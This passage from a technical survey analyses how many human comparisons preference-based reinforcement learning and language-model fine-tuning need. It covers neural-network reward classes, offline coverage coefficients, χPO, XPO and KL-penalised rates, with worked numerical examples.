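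The function class can also increase the number of samples the algorithm actually needs, not only the bound on that number. Dong and colleagues consider a reward that is linear in d features and a learner that allows for any two-layer network with d hidden neurons. Some of these networks add a spike to a linear function. An optimistic learner keeps trying actions where there could still be a spike, and it needs exponentially many samples because each attempt rules out only an exponentially small share of the possibilities. A learner that assumed a linear reward could identify it from d well-chosen actions, because rewards in this problem are observed without noise.

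This example also limits how useful the bounds are for ranking algorithms. Optimism gives nearly the best possible rate for linear rewards, but here it is one of the worst choices once the class includes neural networks, so a ranking derived for one class may not hold for another. Comparing two upper bounds also can't establish which algorithm needs fewer comparisons, because one of the proofs may be looser.

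The analysis is more useful for choosing data. The online algorithms select pairs on which plausible functions disagree. A developer can approximate this rule by training several reward models and labelling the pairs on which their predictions differ most. This approximation loses the exact guarantee, but it doesn't require a value for D or L.

Another option is to aim for less than the best policy. Dong and colleagues' algorithm, ViOlin, looks for an approximate local maximum, meaning an action that small changes can't noticeably improve. It repeatedly fits a model of the reward and picks the action that is best under the model. It fits the slope and curvature of the reward as well as its value, so that changes that improve the modeled reward also improve the true reward. For two-layer networks, the regret against the worst such local maximum grows as T^(3/4)/ε², ignoring constants and logarithms,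 and doesn't depend on the number of inputs.

In some networks every local maximum is also global, so the guarantee covers the best action too. However, ViOlin needs exact rewards, and comparisons are inherently noisy. Dong and colleagues prove that with noisy rewards, any algorithm may need at least order d samples to find even a local maximum.

The localised eluder dimension of Bakhtiari and colleagues is a smaller complexity measure that counts only functions whose expected loss is close to that of the true function. For logistic models, at small enough scales, it reduces the dimension to about d, from a value that can be exponential in the range of the scores. But a class that contains tall spikes usually also contains arbitrarily low ones, which are close enough to a flat function to be counted however strict the limit on expected loss. Localising the dimension therefore doesn't remove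 the exponential dependence for ReLU networks.

### Very wide networks

The most developed reply is that a sufficiently wide network, one with enough neurons in each layer, behaves almost like a linear model. Training changes each weight only slightly from its random starting value, so the output is nearly linear in those changes, with the network's gradient at the start of training as a fixed feature vector. This is called the neural tangent kernel regime.

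The feature vector has one entry per parameter, so applying a linear bound would again make the result depend on the number of parameters p. *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration* (2019) introduced NeuralUCB, an algorithm whose bound depends instead on an effective dimension d̃, which measures how many directions the data use and can be much smaller than p.

For example, suppose the learner has made 1,000 comparisons, each with a feature difference of length 1. One definition of effective dimension is log det(I + V), where V is the information matrix. If the comparisons spread evenly over 10 directions, each direction contributes log(1 + 100), for a total of about 46. If all 1,000 are perpendicular to one another, the total is 1,000 × log 2, or about 693. Doubling the data adds only about 7 to the total in the first case but doubles it in the second.

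Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Dueling Bandits*, extended this approach to comparisons. In each round, their algorithm picks the response with the highest estimated reward and compares it with a second response, chosen for a high estimated reward and a large uncertainty about the difference between the two. Rewards lie between −1 and 1 and verdicts follow the Bradley–Terry model. The regret is of order

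κd̃√T + B√(κλd̃T),

ignoring constants and logarithms, where λ is the strength of a penalty on changes to the weights and B bounds the complexity of the true reward. The first term has the same form as the linear bound κd√T. With κ about 9.5, d̃ = 100 and ε = 0.1, it converts to about 91 million comparisons, with the same omissions. That is only a few times the size of the Skywork dataset.

d̃ depends on the data and can grow with T. The first term is smaller than T only if d̃ stays below √T/κ, and Verma and colleagues assume that d̃ grows more slowly than √T. They expect d̃ to be larger for comparisons than for numerical rewards, because their definition includes every pair of available responses. *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* (2023) shows that the regret bounds of NeuralUCB and a related method grow in proportion to T in the worst case, so the bounds don't guarantee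 any improvement.

The proofs make this worse with a standard assumption that every eigenvalue of the kernel matrix, which has one row for each response in each round, is at least some λ₀ > 0. With T = 1 million rounds, five responses per round, λ = 1 and λ₀ = 0.01, this assumption alone makes NeuralUCB's effective dimension d̃ at least 3,200, so its bound of d̃√T exceeds T. A smaller λ₀ avoids this, but the proof then requires a wider network.

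That width is already unrealistic. For T comparisons and a network of width m, the linear approximation in Verma and colleagues has an error of order T^(4/3)/m^(1/6), which must be at most about 1/T for the proof to work. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the network's depth, and with λ = 1, the width must be at least T¹⁴, or 10⁴² for 1,000 comparisons. The networks in their experiments have two hidden layers of width 50. The algorithms have lower regret than linear methods on two artificial nonlinear rewards with five inputs, but they recompute the features as the network trains, which the theory doesn't allow. The experiments therefore support the selection rule more than the bound.

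The effective dimension is also closely related to the eluder dimension. According to *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the eluder dimension of a kernel class is equivalent to its information gain, and *Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits* (2022) notes that information gain and effective dimension agree up to logarithmic factors. So wide-network analyses get smaller values mainly by restricting the class to rewards that a fixed kernel can represent easily. Dong and colleagues infer that the effective dimension must be exponential in d on their spike problems, since otherwise the wide-network algorithms would solve problems that no algorithm can solve efficiently. Wide-network analysis is still used, for example in *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2026), which covers verdicts that arrive late.

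### Policy gradients with a neural reward

Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF*, study an algorithm closer to practice. It uses a policy gradient method, which improves a policy by small changes to its parameters, as developers of language models often do. The algorithm runs in N phases. In each phase, it does the following:

1. It runs its current policy and records which features the policies so far have covered.
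2. It collects M trajectories from these policies, and people compare each with a trajectory from a fixed baseline policy.
3. It fits a reward model to the comparisons by maximum likelihood.
4. It improves the policy over T iterations with this reward model, adding a bonus for actions that earlier policies covered poorly.

The last step estimates values by running the policy and adding up the estimated rewards, so it doesn't need Bellman completeness. Instead, the theorem includes a term for the fitted value function's error on states that the best policy visits. This error can remain even with unlimited data.

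Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and each episode ends with a fixed probability after every step. For linear rewards, the part of the shortfall that comes from the reward model falls as 1/M^(1/4), where M is the number of comparisons, so halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons. Du and colleagues calculate that the number of comparisons is about 1/T of the total number of samples, because the reward model stays fixed during the T iterations. They think this explains why people gave feedback on less than 1% of the data in earlier experiments. With T = 100, the ratio would be about 1%. But the ratio is small because the policy needs many samples, so the number of comparisons could still be large.

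For neural rewards, the paper uses a two-layer ReLU network of width m with d input features and trains only the first layer. The analysis again treats the network as linear in its starting features, which leaves an error that shrinks as m^(−1/16). Halving this error requires a network 65,536 times as wide. Widening the network also makes the proof's lower bound on the slope of the preference curve shrink exponentially in √m. The table shows both effects for the most favourable case, in which the bounds on trajectory length and on each neuron's starting weights are 1 and the weights hardly move.

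| Width m | m^(−1/16) | Inverse of the smallest slope |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 5 × 10⁸ |
| 10,000 | 0.56 | 7 × 10⁸⁶ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.42 | about 10⁸⁶⁹ |

The required number of comparisons grows as the square of the last column. For m = 100, this gives about 2 × 10¹⁷ comparisons per phase, ignoring all other factors. Much of this number probably comes from the proof, which bounds the network's output by the total size of its weights, even though the true rewards never exceed 1 per step. The bound also contains the product md, the number of trained parameters, so a small effective dimension doesn't reduce it.

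The theorem also relies on an assumption that can't hold as stated. For every starting state-action pair and every policy, the probability that the features lie within a distance x of any given hyperplane through the origin must shrink to zero with x. But the distribution always gives the starting pair itself some fixed positive probability, and with two or more features, some hyperplane through the origin contains that pair's features exactly. The proof would need a weaker version of the assumption.

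Even if that were fixed, the theorem would cover only networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values. Real reward models start from pretrained weights, have many layers and can change their features during training.

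## General classes with a fixed dataset: bounds through data coverage

A learner with a fixed dataset does not explore, so a bound can replace the eluder dimension with a measure of how well the dataset covers the policy that the learner wants to match. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first guarantee of this kind for general classes of reward functions. (The paper that introduced REGIME is a separate work by an overlapping group.)

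### The worst reward that still fits the data

The dataset holds N pairs of trajectories with one verdict each. The first trajectory of a pair comes from a distribution μ₀ and the second from μ₁. The return lies between 0 and r_max and may be any function of the whole trajectory, not only a sum over steps. The learner knows the transitions and the link function. The algorithm, FREEHAND, does the following:

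1. It fits a reward function to the verdicts by maximum likelihood.
2. It keeps every function in the class whose log-likelihood is within a fixed margin of the highest.
3. For each policy, it finds the lowest value that any of these functions gives, measured relative to the average return of a reference distribution, usually μ₁.
4. It returns the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

This algorithm is pessimistic in the same way as the linear one, but it uses a likelihood threshold instead of an ellipsoid. The search in the last two steps is computationally hard in general. For practical use, Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the threshold with a penalty on reward models that fit the verdicts badly. The algorithm then alternates between gradient steps on the policy, to raise the penalised value, and on the reward model, to lower it.

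To state the bound, let e_f(τ₀, τ₁) be the error of a candidate reward function f about the difference in return between two trajectories. The concentrability coefficient C_r is the largest value, over all f in the class, of

(average of e_f with τ₀ from the target policy and τ₁ from the reference) / (root mean square of e_f over pairs like those in the dataset),

or 0 if no candidate gives a positive value. It is large if some candidate is nearly right on the dataset's pairs but badly underrates the target policy. With 𝒩 for the bracketing number of the class, and ignoring constants and logarithms other than log 𝒩, FREEHAND comes within ε of the target policy after

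κ²·C_r²·log 𝒩/ε² comparisons.

The proof first shows that the true reward function is very likely among those kept. Every function kept also predicts verdicts well on pairs like those in the dataset, and the factor κ converts this into accuracy about returns. As in the linear case, the shortfall is then at most the amount by which the pessimistic estimate undervalues the target, and C_r bounds that amount. For linear rewards, log 𝒩 is about d, and a version of C_r computed on the actual dataset is at most the linear coverage term. This gives the result of Zhu and colleagues, up to logarithmic factors.

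The target can be any policy, not only the best one. If the target is the policy that produced the reference trajectories, C_r is 0 and, with high probability, the learned policy is at least as good as the target.

Data coverage, measured by C_r², replaces the eluder dimension in these bounds. Take the earlier class with one good response among a million. If the dataset draws responses uniformly, C_r² is 250,000, and with returns between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 9 billion comparisons. If half of the responses in the dataset are the good one, C_r² falls to 0.5 and the bound to about 18,000. Both bounds omit constants and other logarithms. The class is the same in both cases, but only someone who already produces the good response half the time can supply the second dataset.

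### Coverage of steps and coverage of trajectories

In ordinary offline reinforcement learning, per-step coverage is enough. The per-step coefficient C_st is the largest ratio, over all steps, states and actions, of how often the target policy visits a state–action pair to how often that pair appears in the data. The trajectory coefficient C_tr is the same ratio for whole trajectories. With μ₁ as the reference, C_r² is at most C_tr.

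C_tr can be far larger than C_st. Suppose there is one state and two actions, the target policy always picks the first action, and the data come from a policy that picks each action with probability 1/2 at every step. Then C_st is 2 for any horizon H, but the target policy's trajectory has probability 1/2^H under the policy that generated the data.

| Horizon H | C_st | C_tr | C_r², any function of the trajectory | C_r², sum of step rewards |
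|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 32 | 15.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,024 | about 510 | 5 |
| 50 | 2 | 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 25 |

The last column grows only as H/2. When the return is a sum over steps and the data vary each action independently, the learner can work out each step's reward without seeing the target's trajectory. A large C_tr therefore doesn't always mean the learner needs many comparisons.

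It fails if the actions vary together in the data. The first lower bound of Zhan and colleagues uses a dataset with only two distinct trajectories, which differ in their last two actions. The two possible reward functions are both sums of per-step rewards.

| Last two actions | In the data | Return under the first function | Return under the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| a¹, a² | half the time | 1 | 1 |
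| a², a¹ | half the time | 1 | 1 |
| a¹, a¹ | never | 2 | 0 |
| a², a² | never | 0 | 2 |

Both actions appear at both steps, so C_st is again 2. But the two trajectories have equal returns under either function, so every verdict is equally likely to go either way and gives no information about which function is correct. Any policy's shortfalls under the two functions add up to 2, so it falls short by at least 1 under one of them, however many comparisons the dataset contains.

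A learner that saw the reward of each step could solve this problem with one trajectory, but one that saw only the exact total return of each trajectory would fail, as does a learner given comparisons. The difficulty therefore comes from feedback on whole trajectories, not from comparisons.

The second lower bound allows the return to be any function of the trajectory. One trajectory, which makes up a fraction 1/C_tr of the data, is either slightly better or slightly worse than all the others. Only comparisons that include it help, and detecting a difference of ε takes about 1/ε² of them, so the learner needs on the order of C_tr/ε² comparisons in total. With ε = 0.1, that is about 100,000 for H = 10 in the first table and about 10¹⁷ for H = 50, ignoring constants. FREEHAND's bound has the same dependence on C_tr and ε.

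*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still assumes trajectory coverage, citing the lower bounds as the reason, and matches FREEHAND's bound on the number of labelled comparisons.

Transitions are easier to learn because the learner observes them directly. When FREEHAND must also learn them, the shortfall gains a term of order H·r_max·C_P·√(log 𝒩_P/N), where 𝒩_P is the bracketing number of the transition class and C_P measures coverage one step at a time.

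### Comparing actions by their advantage

The trajectory coefficient disappears if people compare two actions at the same state by the best return still attainable after each. An action's advantage is this return minus the best action's, so it is 0 for the best action and negative for worse ones. Zhu and colleagues had no guarantee for such comparisons when the data cover only part of the state space.

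The version of FREEHAND for action comparisons fits an advantage function at each step by maximum likelihood, then picks the action with the highest estimated advantage. Each comparison concerns a single step, so errors at different steps can't cancel as they did in the lower bound. The data must cover the states that the best policy visits and the actions it takes there, and one of the two compared actions must range over all the alternatives. In the example with two equally frequent actions, the coefficient is at most 2 for any horizon.

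The link constant also improves. For H = 10 and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, it falls from about 22,000 to about 5 if one wrong action never reduces the total reward by more than 1 because the learner can recover afterwards.

The algorithm assumes that near-ties between the best action and another are rare, and uses no pessimism. If the best action always wins by a fixed gap, the number of comparisons grows only as 1/ε. If the probability of a gap smaller than x shrinks in proportion to x², the number grows as 1/ε². If it shrinks only in proportion to x, the number grows as 1/ε³.

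The drawback is that such comparisons require foresight from the judge. A person may have enough foresight for a board game with a few moves left, but probably not for the first word of a long answer.

### What a practitioner could estimate

A practitioner can calculate κ from an assumed link function and range of returns. The number of parameters gives an upper limit on log 𝒩, but for large networks this limit is as unhelpful here as in the online bounds.

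C_r is harder to compute because it involves a maximum over the whole class and depends on the best policy and the true reward function, both of which are unknown. The practitioner can choose a known policy as the target and let any function in the class replace the true reward function, which cannot lower the coefficient. Computing the maximum then means searching for two networks that agree on the dataset's pairs but disagree about the target policy. Finding them suggests poor coverage, but, as with the online bonuses, failing to find them does not prove that coverage is good.

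Developers can check coverage more directly with language models, because they can compute the probability of any response under both the trained policy and the reference policy. The ratio of these probabilities measures coverage, but it is a product of per-token ratios. If a policy makes each of a response's 100 tokens 10% more likely than the reference policy does, the ratio for the whole response is about 14,000. Averages of such ratios are also hard to estimate from samples. If one response in 10,000 has a ratio of a billion, it adds 100,000 to the average, but a sample of 1,000 responses will miss it about 90% of the time.

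### A penalty that matches the uncertainty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, build this ratio into the training objective. They treat a response as a single action, draw both responses of each pair from the reference policy π_ref, and assume Bradley–Terry verdicts with rewards between 0 and R_max. They measure the coverage of a policy π by

C^π = the average of π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) over responses drawn from π.

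The average error of the learned reward under π is at most of order √C^π times its error on the dataset. The χ²-divergence equals (C^π − 1)/2, so using it as a penalty gives a penalty that grows with the possible error.

KL divergence grows much more slowly than C^π. Suppose a policy gives half its probability to a response that the reference policy produces one time in a million. The KL divergence is about 6.2, while C^π is about 250,000. With a penalty strength of β = 0.05, the KL penalty is 0.31, so overestimating that response's reward by 1 outweighs it. A penalty of βC^π would be 12,500.

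The algorithm, χPO, changes one line of DPO. Where DPO uses β·log(π/π_ref) as the implied reward, χPO uses

β·(π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref)),

and it clips the difference between two responses to the range from −2R_max to 2R_max. This corresponds to a penalty that adds the χ² and KL divergences. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.05, the best policy under this penalty can make a response at most about 21 times as likely as the reference policy does, up to a constant. Under the KL penalty alone, the limit is about 485 million times.

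Huang and colleagues illustrate the effect with one prompt and four responses. The reference policy produces a safe response, with reward 1/2, half the time. It produces each of two rare responses with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons, and otherwise produces a worthless one. One rare response has reward 1 and the other 0, but the learner doesn't know which. About 14% of the time, neither rare response appears in the data, and maximum likelihood may then favour the wrong one.

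For n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, DPO then gives the bad response 96% of the time and falls short of the safe response by 0.48. χPO gives the bad response 0.5% of the time and falls short by 0.003. A larger β helps DPO but also makes the worthless response more likely, and even with the best β, about 0.15, DPO falls short by 0.03.

For a suitable β, and if the policy class contains the best policy under the penalty, the shortfall of χPO against a target policy π is of order

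R_max·e^(2R_max)·√(C^π·log|Π|/n),

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. The guarantee needs good coverage of the target only, whereas guarantees for DPO need good coverage of every policy in the class. The best β depends on C^π and the true values of policies, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose it from data. A choice that ignores C^π leads to a bound with C^π in place of √C^π, which for C^π = 10 means 10 times as many comparisons.

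χPO doesn't reduce the complexity of the class. With R_max = 1, C^π = 10, ε = 0.1 and the earlier estimate of 89 billion for the logarithm of the number of networks with 8 billion parameters, the bound is about 5 × 10¹⁵ comparisons, ignoring constants and other logarithms.

Huang and colleagues used both methods to train a language model with 1 billion parameters to summarise online posts. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the resulting summaries to a baseline, averaged over three runs.

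| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The first row is a standard setting for DPO, and the difference there is not significant. χPO tolerates a weak penalty and long training much better than DPO, as the theory predicts. The experiment doesn't test how many comparisons either method needs.

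The weaker coverage requirement also suffices only when a reward function can represent the preferences. For other preferences, Huang and colleagues construct two problems in which the data cover the von Neumann winner (a policy that no other policy beats) well, but every algorithm has a duality gap above a fixed constant on one of them for any n. To find such a policy, the learner also needs data on its possible opponents. Their iterative version of χPO works if, for every policy, the data cover some opponent that does nearly as well against it as the strongest one.

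### Choosing which pairs to label

Often the trajectories already exist and only the labels cost money. A learner can then choose which pairs to have labeled, which can improve its estimate of the reward but not of the transitions. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore measures the learned policy against the one the same data would yield if the true reward were known, and doesn't aim to do better.

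*OPRIDE* trains several reward models on resampled labels and a value function for each. It then queries the pair of trajectories whose difference in value varies most between two of the value functions. If one function gives the trajectories values of 8 and 3 and the other gives 4 and 6, this disagreement is (8 − 3) − (4 − 6) = 7. If the second function gives 7 and 2 instead, the disagreement is 0, because both functions put the first trajectory 5 higher. After the last query, the algorithm trains a policy by ordinary offline reinforcement learning. It discounts future rewards more heavily wherever the value estimates vary most, which is a form of pessimism.

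The theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1 per step and a discount factor γ, so returns can reach 1/(1 − γ). For N unlabelled trajectories and K comparisons, the expected shortfall is of order

√(C†·L_Q/N)/(1 − γ) + √(κ·D·L_R/(K(1 − γ))),

ignoring constants and other logarithms. L_Q is the logarithm of the number of candidate value functions and policies, and D and L_R are the eluder dimension and the log-size of the class of return differences. The coefficient C† measures per-step coverage and appears only in the first term, so more unlabelled data can make up for poor coverage. The eluder dimension returns in the second term because the learner again chooses what to ask.

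The theorem does not contradict the lower bound of Zhan and colleagues, which rules out guarantees based on per-step coverage. The theorem covers an idealised algorithm that picks two policies and asks about new trajectories sampled from them. In the lower-bound example, this algorithm could request a comparison that includes the missing trajectory a¹, a¹. The practical algorithm chooses only from the dataset, where the two available trajectories always have equal returns. Comparing short segments could still help, because if people judged the last step alone, they would prefer the better action 73% of the time.

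The experiments limited each method to 10 comparisons of 50-step segments per task. On ten simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, *OPRIDE* reached an average normalised score of 65.3, against 57.0 for the best earlier method. On six maze tasks, the scores were 56.8 and 52.8. The paper connects the theorem to the finding that about ten comparisons are usually enough, but the bound is far above ten. With γ = 0.99, a target shortfall of a tenth of the range, D = L_R = 10 and the smallest possible κ of 4, the second term requires about 400 comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. If returns can differ by 100, κ is about 10⁴³ rather than 4.

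The choice of pairs made a large difference. On seven Meta-World tasks, with the same adjustment of the discount factor, the average score was 58 for random pairs, 57 for pairs on which the reward models disagreed and 83 for pairs chosen by the value-based rule. Labelling pairs on which reward models disagree is the usual substitute for the exact bonus in the online algorithms, but here it was no better than labelling random pairs. A likely reason is that reward models can disagree about behaviour that doesn't affect which policy is best.

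However, some of the scores depend little on the comparisons. On the object-pushing task, a policy trained with zero reward everywhere scored 57.5, almost as high as *OPRIDE*'s 59.1, because offline algorithms tend to stay close to the behaviour in the data. On a sweeping task, the corresponding scores were 29.0 and 78.5, so the ten comparisons clearly helped there.

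## Online fine-tuning with a KL penalty

In online fine-tuning, the language model produces new responses during training and people compare them, so the learner can collect data that a fixed dataset lacks. Developers usually still start from a capable model, the reference policy π_ref, and keep the KL penalty. The penalty changes which policy is best and can also change how many comparisons the learner needs.

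### The best policy under the penalty

For a prompt x and a response y drawn from the policy π, the objective is

J_β(π) = average of [r(x, y) − β·log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))].

The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence of π from π_ref, and β is the strength of the penalty. Some papers write η for 1/β. A policy is ε-optimal in this setting if its J_β is within ε of the maximum.

To find the best policy, fix a prompt and define

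π*(y) = π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/β)/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives

r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z.

Substituting this expression for the reward in the objective gives

J_β(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

The divergence KL(π‖π*) is 0 if the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. So π* is the best policy, and any other policy falls short by exactly β·KL(π‖π*).

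Suppose one response has reward 1, all others have reward 0, and the reference policy produces the good response one time in a million. With β = 0.1, the factor e^(1/β) is about 22,000, and the best policy produces the good response only 2% of the time. With β = 0.05, the factor is about 485 million, and the best policy produces the good response 99.8% of the time.

DPO uses this formula for r(y) to write a reward in terms of a policy, with β·log Z as the term that depends only on the prompt. The formula also holds for whole trajectories if transitions are deterministic, as they are when a language model adds one token at a time. With random transitions, it no longer holds for each trajectory.

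### Exploratory Preference Optimization

In each round, online DPO fits a policy to all comparisons so far, draws two responses from that policy, asks which is better and adds the answer to the data. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that this can fail even with only two possible responses. If the reference policy almost never produces the better one, both samples are nearly always the worse one, and comparing a response with itself gives no information. For any β below about 0.087, they construct a reference policy for which, with constant probability, every policy that online DPO produces in the first ½·e^(1/(8β)) rounds falls short of the optimum by at least 1/8. That is about 134,000 rounds for β = 0.01 and 36 billion for β = 0.005.

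Their algorithm, XPO, makes two changes. It draws only one of the two responses from the current policy and the other from the reference policy. It also adds one term to the DPO loss, so that the next policy minimises

α·Σ log π(ỹᵢ) − Σ log σ(β·log(π(winner)/π_ref(winner)) − β·log(π(loser)/π_ref(loser))).

Here ỹᵢ is the response the reference policy produced in round i, and α controls how strongly the algorithm explores. The second sum is the usual DPO loss. The first sum lowers the probability of responses the reference policy produces, which leaves more probability for others. In the example with two responses, every policy fits comparisons between identical responses equally well, so the first sum determines which policy the algorithm chooses. It shifts probability to the rare response until the algorithm tries it.

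The added term is a form of optimism. Averaged over reference responses, β·log(π/π_ref) equals the average reward that the policy implies for those responses, minus the highest penalised value attainable under that reward. Making this difference small means choosing a policy with a large improvement over the reference policy under its own implied reward.

XPO needs no confidence set like PbOP's, because its proof splits the shortfall of the current policy into two parts:

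1. The first part is β times the average of log π − log π* over reference responses. The added term controls it directly.
2. The second part is the error of the implied reward on the policy's own new responses, relative to reference responses. If the class has small coverability, defined below, the squared errors on past data bound this part, and the DPO loss controls those.

Apart from statistical error, XPO minimises the sum of these two bounds. The sum is zero at the policy π*, so it is at most zero at the minimiser. The argument doesn't require identifying which other reward functions remain plausible.

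The theorem assumes returns between 0 and R_max, deterministic transitions after the prompt, Bradley–Terry verdicts and a policy class Π that contains π*. For every policy in the class and every response, log(π/π_ref) must also lie between −V_max/β and V_max/β. Ignoring constants and other logarithms, XPO then finds an ε-optimal policy after

(V_max + R_max)²·e^(4R_max)·C_cov·log|Π|/ε² comparisons,

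where C_cov is the coverability coefficient. With R_max = V_max = 1, C_cov = 2, log|Π| = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is about 440,000 comparisons, with the same omissions. The penalty strength β doesn't appear in the bound except through C_cov and V_max. A developer can therefore make β small enough for the guarantee to cover the plain reward too, as long as those two stay bounded.

The bound still contains log|Π|, so it is as impractical as χPO's for networks with billions of parameters. The theorem also sets α using C_cov, which a developer doesn't know. Its guarantee applies to the best policy produced during training, which the developer has to identify with validation data. The added term also makes the loss non-convex even for loglinear policies, so gradient descent may not find the minimum. In a small experiment, Xie and colleagues matched the performance of other online DPO variants with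 much less preference data.

### How large coverability is for long responses

The coverability coefficient C_cov is the largest ratio π(τ)/μ(τ) over all policies π in the class and all trajectories τ, where μ is the distribution over trajectories that makes this largest ratio as small as possible. Unlike concentrability, which uses a similar ratio for an existing dataset, coverability depends only on the problem and the policy class.

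For a single prompt, the best μ gives each response a probability proportional to the highest that any policy in the class gives it. C_cov is the sum of these highest probabilities over all responses. It is 1 if the class has only one policy, and it equals the number of responses if every response has a policy that always produces it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, that number is about 10⁴⁷⁰.

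Xie and colleagues also give the upper bound e^(V_max/β), which comes from using the reference policy as μ. With V_max = 1, this bound is about 22,000 for β = 0.1 and 3 × 10⁴³ for β = 0.01.

The true value can be far smaller, even for long responses. The table gives C_cov for toy models with a two-token vocabulary, where a policy consists of the probabilities p of choosing the first token.

| What a policy can adjust | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
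|---|---|---|
| One p between 0 and 1, shared by all positions | 13 | 40 |
| One p between 0 and 1 for each block of 100 tokens | 13 | 1.6 × 10¹¹ |
| A separate p between 0.45 and 0.55 at each position | 14,000 | 2.5 × 10⁴¹ |

In the first row, using a reference policy with p = 1/2 as μ would give a ratio of about 10³⁰ for 100 tokens, compared with 13 for the best μ. Coverability therefore stays small when a few shared settings control the whole response, but it grows exponentially with the number of parts that policies can adjust independently. A language model has billions of adjustable weights, so its coverability may not be small, but it could be if fine-tuning mainly changes general traits such as tone or length.

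### Learning from outcomes alone

Coverability also gives bounds for problems with random transitions. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* studies a learner that sees only the total reward of each trajectory. The paper uses a per-step version of C_cov, with ratios for single state–action pairs instead of trajectories. For the robot on a grid of 100 cells with four moves, this version is at most 400 for any horizon. For a language model, the state includes all the tokens so far, so the state–action pair at the last step contains the whole response and the two versions are equal.

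Each round of the algorithm has two steps:

1. It picks a Q-function and a reward function together. The pair should predict a high value at the initial state, satisfy the consistency condition between steps and fit the observed totals.
2. For each h from 1 to H, it runs the resulting policy for h steps and then switches to a fixed reference policy. Runs that switch at neighbouring steps differ in one step of the policy, which helps to separate that step's contribution to the total.

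With returns between 0 and 1 and classes that satisfy realizability and completeness, the algorithm needs about

C_cov·H³·L/ε² episodes,

ignoring constants and other logarithms, where L is the logarithm of the covering number. For C_cov = L = H = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is about 10 million episodes, with the same omissions. This is only about H times the bound for GOLF, which sees the reward of every step.

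Fitting a reward function first and exploring with it afterwards can fail. In the paper's example, a wrong reward estimate keeps the learner in a region where it never collects the data that would correct the estimate, however many episodes it runs.

When the feedback consists of comparisons, the algorithm replaces the squared error on totals with the logistic loss and compares every trajectory with one from the reference policy. It also measures the predicted value relative to the reference policy's estimated value, since comparisons give information only about differences. The bound on the number of comparisons has the same form, with an additional constant that depends on the steepness of the preference curve.

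Learning from only the total reward can still take exponentially more episodes than learning from each step's reward when the bound depends on the structure of the reward instead of on coverability. The paper constructs two-step problems with known transitions and rewards that are generalised linear functions of d features. About d²/ε² episodes are enough with per-step rewards, but with only totals, any algorithm needs a number of episodes exponential in d to get within 0.1 of the best policy.

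The leaky neurons from earlier show how this can happen. Suppose the first step's reward is leaky(x) and the second's is 0.01·leaky(−x), where x is a linear function of the first action's features minus a threshold. x can be computed from either reward, so a learner that sees one of them can find the weights by linear regression. The sum of the rewards is an ordinary ReLU, which is 0 except in a small region, so a learner that sees only the total has to search for that region. These problems have an exponentially large C_cov, so they don't contradict the upper bound.

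### Why the penalty can speed up learning

XPO's bound grows as 1/ε², the same rate as without a penalty. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, showed that the penalty can reduce this to 1/ε. The older proofs bounded the shortfall by the error of the estimated reward, which falls as 1/√n after n comparisons. With the penalty, the shortfall is at most

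(1/β)·(average squared error of the reward),

where the average is over responses from a policy between the learned one and the best one. The squared error falls as 1/n, so an ε-optimal policy takes a number of comparisons proportional to 1/(βε).

The squared error comes from the same curvature as DPO's 1/n rate. With a KL penalty, a tiny error shifts the response probabilities only a little, whereas without one it can make the learner switch completely from the best response to another.

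For example, suppose the reference policy produces two responses equally often, and the first has a reward 0.05 higher than the second. The learner underestimates this difference by 0.1, so it estimates that the second is better by 0.05.

| Penalty β | Shortfall |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.012 |
| 0.01 | 0.049 |
| none | 0.05 |

The penalty makes the mistake much cheaper when it is strong, but hardly matters at β = 0.01.

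### What happens when the penalty is weak

Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound for comparisons. For β below 1/4 and ε below 1/256, every algorithm needs at least order

min(L/(βε), L/ε²) comparisons

on some problem, where L is the logarithm of the reward class's covering number. The fast rate is therefore an improvement only if ε is smaller than β. Ignoring L and constants, for ε = 0.001 the bound is 10,000 comparisons with β = 0.1 and 100,000 with β = 0.01. With β = 0.001 it reaches 1 million, the same as without a penalty.

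This also makes the fast rate less useful to someone who cares only about the plain reward. If the best response has a probability of one in a million under the reference policy, always producing it has a KL divergence of 13.8. The penalty can then reduce the reward by up to 13.8β, so keeping that loss below ε requires β to be at most ε/13.8. But then 1/(βε) is at least 13.8/ε², which is no better than the 1/ε² rate. The fast rate helps developers who want the penalty for its own sake, for example to preserve abilities the model already has.

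The upper bound in the same paper comes from an algorithm with two stages. It first collects comparisons of responses from the reference policy, fits a reward and computes the best policy for it. It then collects more comparisons using this intermediate policy and fits the reward again. With rewards between 0 and B, and ignoring constants, the two stages need

e^B·D²·L/β² and e^B·L/(βε) comparisons.

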